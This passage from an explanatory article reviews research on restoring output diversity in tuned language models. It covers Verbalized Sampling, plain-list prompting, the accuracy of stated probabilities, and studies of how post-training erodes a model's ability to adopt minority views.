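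Removing the template also removes some of the benefit of tuning. Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and tested it with and without the template. With the template, it solved 39% of a set of grade-school maths problems and scored 31% on IFEval's format instructions. Without it, the scores were 24% and 16%, slightly below the base model's 26% and 18%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from answers that ignore the request. Most users can't remove the template anyway, because a chatbot's software adds it automatically.

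### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, works inside the chat format. The user asks the model to write five responses to a request, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, with each response's probability below 0.10. The model can also reason step by step before it writes the five responses, or the user can ask for five more in the next turn.

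Their argument for the method starts from a model that has collapsed completely, so that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. They assume that this reply is the one the base model finds most likely. What the user ends up with then depends on the kind of reply requested:

| Request | The model's only reply | Chance that the user gets joke $y_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| One joke | The base model's most likely joke | 1 for that joke, 0 for all others |
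| $k$ jokes | A fixed list | $1/k$, if the user picks evenly |
| $k$ jokes with probabilities | A fixed list with probabilities $p_i$ | $p_i$, if the user picks according to them |

Only the last request can reproduce an uneven distribution. If each $p_i$ equals the base model's probability for that joke, the user draws each joke with the same probability as the base model. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each $p_i$ changes each joke's probability of being drawn by at most $\varepsilon$.

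The proof shows only that such a reply could exist. It requires a list of every possible answer, which is realistic for the 50 US states but not for stories. It also assumes that the tuned model can state the base model's probabilities accurately. The version that asks for tail responses does not fit the proof, because five probabilities below 0.10 add up to less than half. In that version, the probability limit probably works as an instruction to be unusual. Lowering the limit did make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash give more varied answers.

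The main experiments depart further from the theory. In the proof, a distribution is better than a list because responses are drawn according to their stated probabilities, but the creative-writing tests counted every response equally. If Verbalized Sampling beat a plain list in these tests, it was because asking for probabilities changed what the models wrote.

### How much better than a list?

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. They asked for either one response per call or five, with or without a probability for each of the five. The first three rows of the table show the embedding distances they reported, averaged over nine models (ten for jokes). The last three rows show people's ratings of how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

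| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding distance (%) | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance (%) | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

In the paper's headline result, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one response at a time. It gave only 1.1 to 1.2 times the diversity of asking for a plain list. The list alone produced 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 85% for jokes. Verbalized Sampling still gave more diversity than the list in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

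Lists do well on this measure partly because the earlier items are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. But lists can also raise the score of a model that gives the same response every time. A collapsed model that told the same joke 30 times when asked for one at a time would score 0. If it instead gave the same list of five unrelated jokes six times, it would score 83%, even though a user who asked again would get no new jokes.

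The human ratings favour Verbalized Sampling more. Raters saw almost no benefit from requesting a list of stories, but a clear benefit from also requesting probabilities. However, the study used one model per task and 30 pairs of responses per method, too few to be confident about a difference of 0.3 points.

Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the average embedding distance further, to 25.8% for poems and 38.2% for stories. No experiment combined reasoning with a plain list, so it is unclear whether the probabilities contributed to this improvement. Quality changed little on average. For stories, the judge's score fell from 59.7 with single responses to 56.9 with a list and 56.5 with Verbalized Sampling, with the largest drops in smaller models.

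In another headline result, Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity in poems by Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. When asked for one poem at a time, the tuned model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout tuning.

Meta's own tuned version of the same base model allows a rough comparison of Verbalized Sampling with a plain list. Its poems scored 12.4% for diversity when requested one at a time, 24.2% in a plain list and 28.0% with Verbalized Sampling, or 27%, 53% and 62% of the base model's score. A user who asks for five poems may get about half of the base model's variety, though some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems.

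Zhang and colleagues also used the methods to write training data. They had two models write 1,000 maths questions by each method and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on maths tests was 30.6% with questions written one at a time, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. Asking for a list again accounted for about two thirds of Verbalized Sampling's gain over single questions.

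### Are the stated probabilities right?

If the stated probabilities were accurate, a program could draw from the list and return each answer as often as it should appear. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. They averaged ten replies and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, so by a standard bound, no more than about a quarter of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions identical. When asked for one state at a time, models kept answering California or Texas.

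This suggests that the model can estimate well which states people write about most. It is less certain that it can describe a base model's distribution, because RedPajama is only a proxy for Claude's training data, which Anthropic has not published. Averaging ten replies also cancels some of the error in each. States are an easy case too, because there are few of them and their differences in size are well known.

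Jang and colleagues likewise found GPT-4o much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it, so it makes sense to have a program draw from the probabilities the model states. For a fair die, those probabilities are unnecessary because the program can pick evenly from a list of the six sides.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues did use the stated probabilities. Nine models played people being asked by a persuader to give up to $2 to a children's charity. The researchers compared the simulated donations with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions match.

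| Method | Average gap from human donations |
|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 0.390 |
| Plain list | 0.287 |
| Five candidates, drawn by stated probability | 0.246 |
| Model chooses the number of candidates, drawn evenly | 0.198 |

Ignoring the stated probabilities gave the best match. The last two methods also differ in the number of candidates, so this result doesn't show that using the probabilities made the match worse, but it provides no evidence that they were needed.

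A direct check for stories or jokes would be to ask a tuned model to state probabilities for a set of recognisable plots or punchlines, then sample the base model thousands of times and count how often each one appears. The tuned model's own frequencies would be the wrong standard if the aim is to recover the variety it had before tuning. For example, a model that tells one joke nine times out of ten should not give that joke a probability of 90%.

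### An independent comparison

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. A repeated answer earns nothing. These are the percentages for 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended requests:

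| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Same request, with probabilities | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| Verbalized Sampling instructions, asking for all answers | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| Same instructions, without probabilities | 24.6 | 16.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as or worse than their plain request. The last two rows show that asking for probabilities is not the main reason, because doing so slightly improved the result when the other instructions stayed the same. Adding it to the plain request lowered the result. Its effect therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and for GPT-4o the choice of instructions mattered more.

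This is not an exact replication. The prompts asked for all possible answers, while Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five, and the score rewards quality as well as difference. They also found that more capable models gained more from their method, and both models here are fairly old. But GPT-4o, by far the more capable of the two, did worse with Verbalized Sampling relative to the plain request, the opposite of that trend.

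Liu and colleagues also found that asking for lists lowered the quality of answers. They took requests that people had sent to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from randomly chosen models. Asking for all possible answers instead of one at a time raised the average number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered their quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers got worse further down the list, and on another set of requests their average length fell by about two thirds.

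Separate lists from the same model also overlap. GPT-5.4, which gave about seven answers per reply, produced only 27 distinct answers among 50. Using several models helps a little. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to choose among 18 models for each request, which raised coverage from 23.8% for the best single model to 26.3%. Choosing the best model for every request would have raised it to 33.0%.

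For someone who wants a handful of ideas, asking for several at once helps most. Also asking for probabilities may add a little, at least with the prompt Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at inference, when a model is in use, cannot by themselves restore the lost variety. This seems to conflict with the results for lists and Verbalized Sampling, but the only inference change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. They still asked for one answer at a time and compared separate answers to the same prompt. A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still write five different ones when asked for them in a single reply. Their conclusion holds for the change they tested but is too broad if it covers every prompt, since prompts have recovered much of the variety in poems, though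 not all of it.

A prompt can restore only what the model is still able to produce. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning can damage that ability too. They distinguish a model's default, the view it expresses when the prompt favours none, from its in-context steerability, its ability to take a particular view when told to. For example, a model that always defends individual choice by default might still argue well for the collective good on request.

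Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then told each model which end of the value to follow, and counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching option for both ends.

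The models' default answers changed before their steerability declined. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. Steerability then fell as training continued, even on topics left out of the training. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty also reduced steerability. When steering failed, the model gave the trained answer regardless of which value it had been told to follow.

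Most of these failures were not refusals. When Dierking and colleagues asked only which option expressed the requested value, the models usually failed on the same questions. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on this recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same. The recognition and steering prompts used similar wording, so part of the recovery may simply be transfer between them. The multiple-choice results also overstate the loss. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

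The experiment pushed models much harder in one direction than ordinary post-training does, so it does not show that today's chatbots have lost views in this way. It still shows that a prompt that restores variety in poems may not restore it in opinions. If a model can no longer identify which answer a minority view supports, asking it for five views with probabilities may produce five versions of the majority view.

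Developers can also protect variety during training. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, tuning on the same instructions without the chat format raised the embedding distance on Reddit story ideas from 0.42 to 0.53 and maths accuracy from 39% to 44%, though accuracy on one set of programming problems fell from 16% to 13%. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer sets a target frequency $q(s)$ for each view $s$ and training penalizes departures from it. If ordinary RLHF would express view $s$ with frequency $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$, the theoretically optimal frequency is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. With a 50–50 target and $\alpha = 0.5$, a 99–1 split becomes about 91–9. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the views on one value closer to the target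 while reward training shifted another. But it matches the target across many prompts taken together, so a model could meet the target and still take the same side of any particular question every time.
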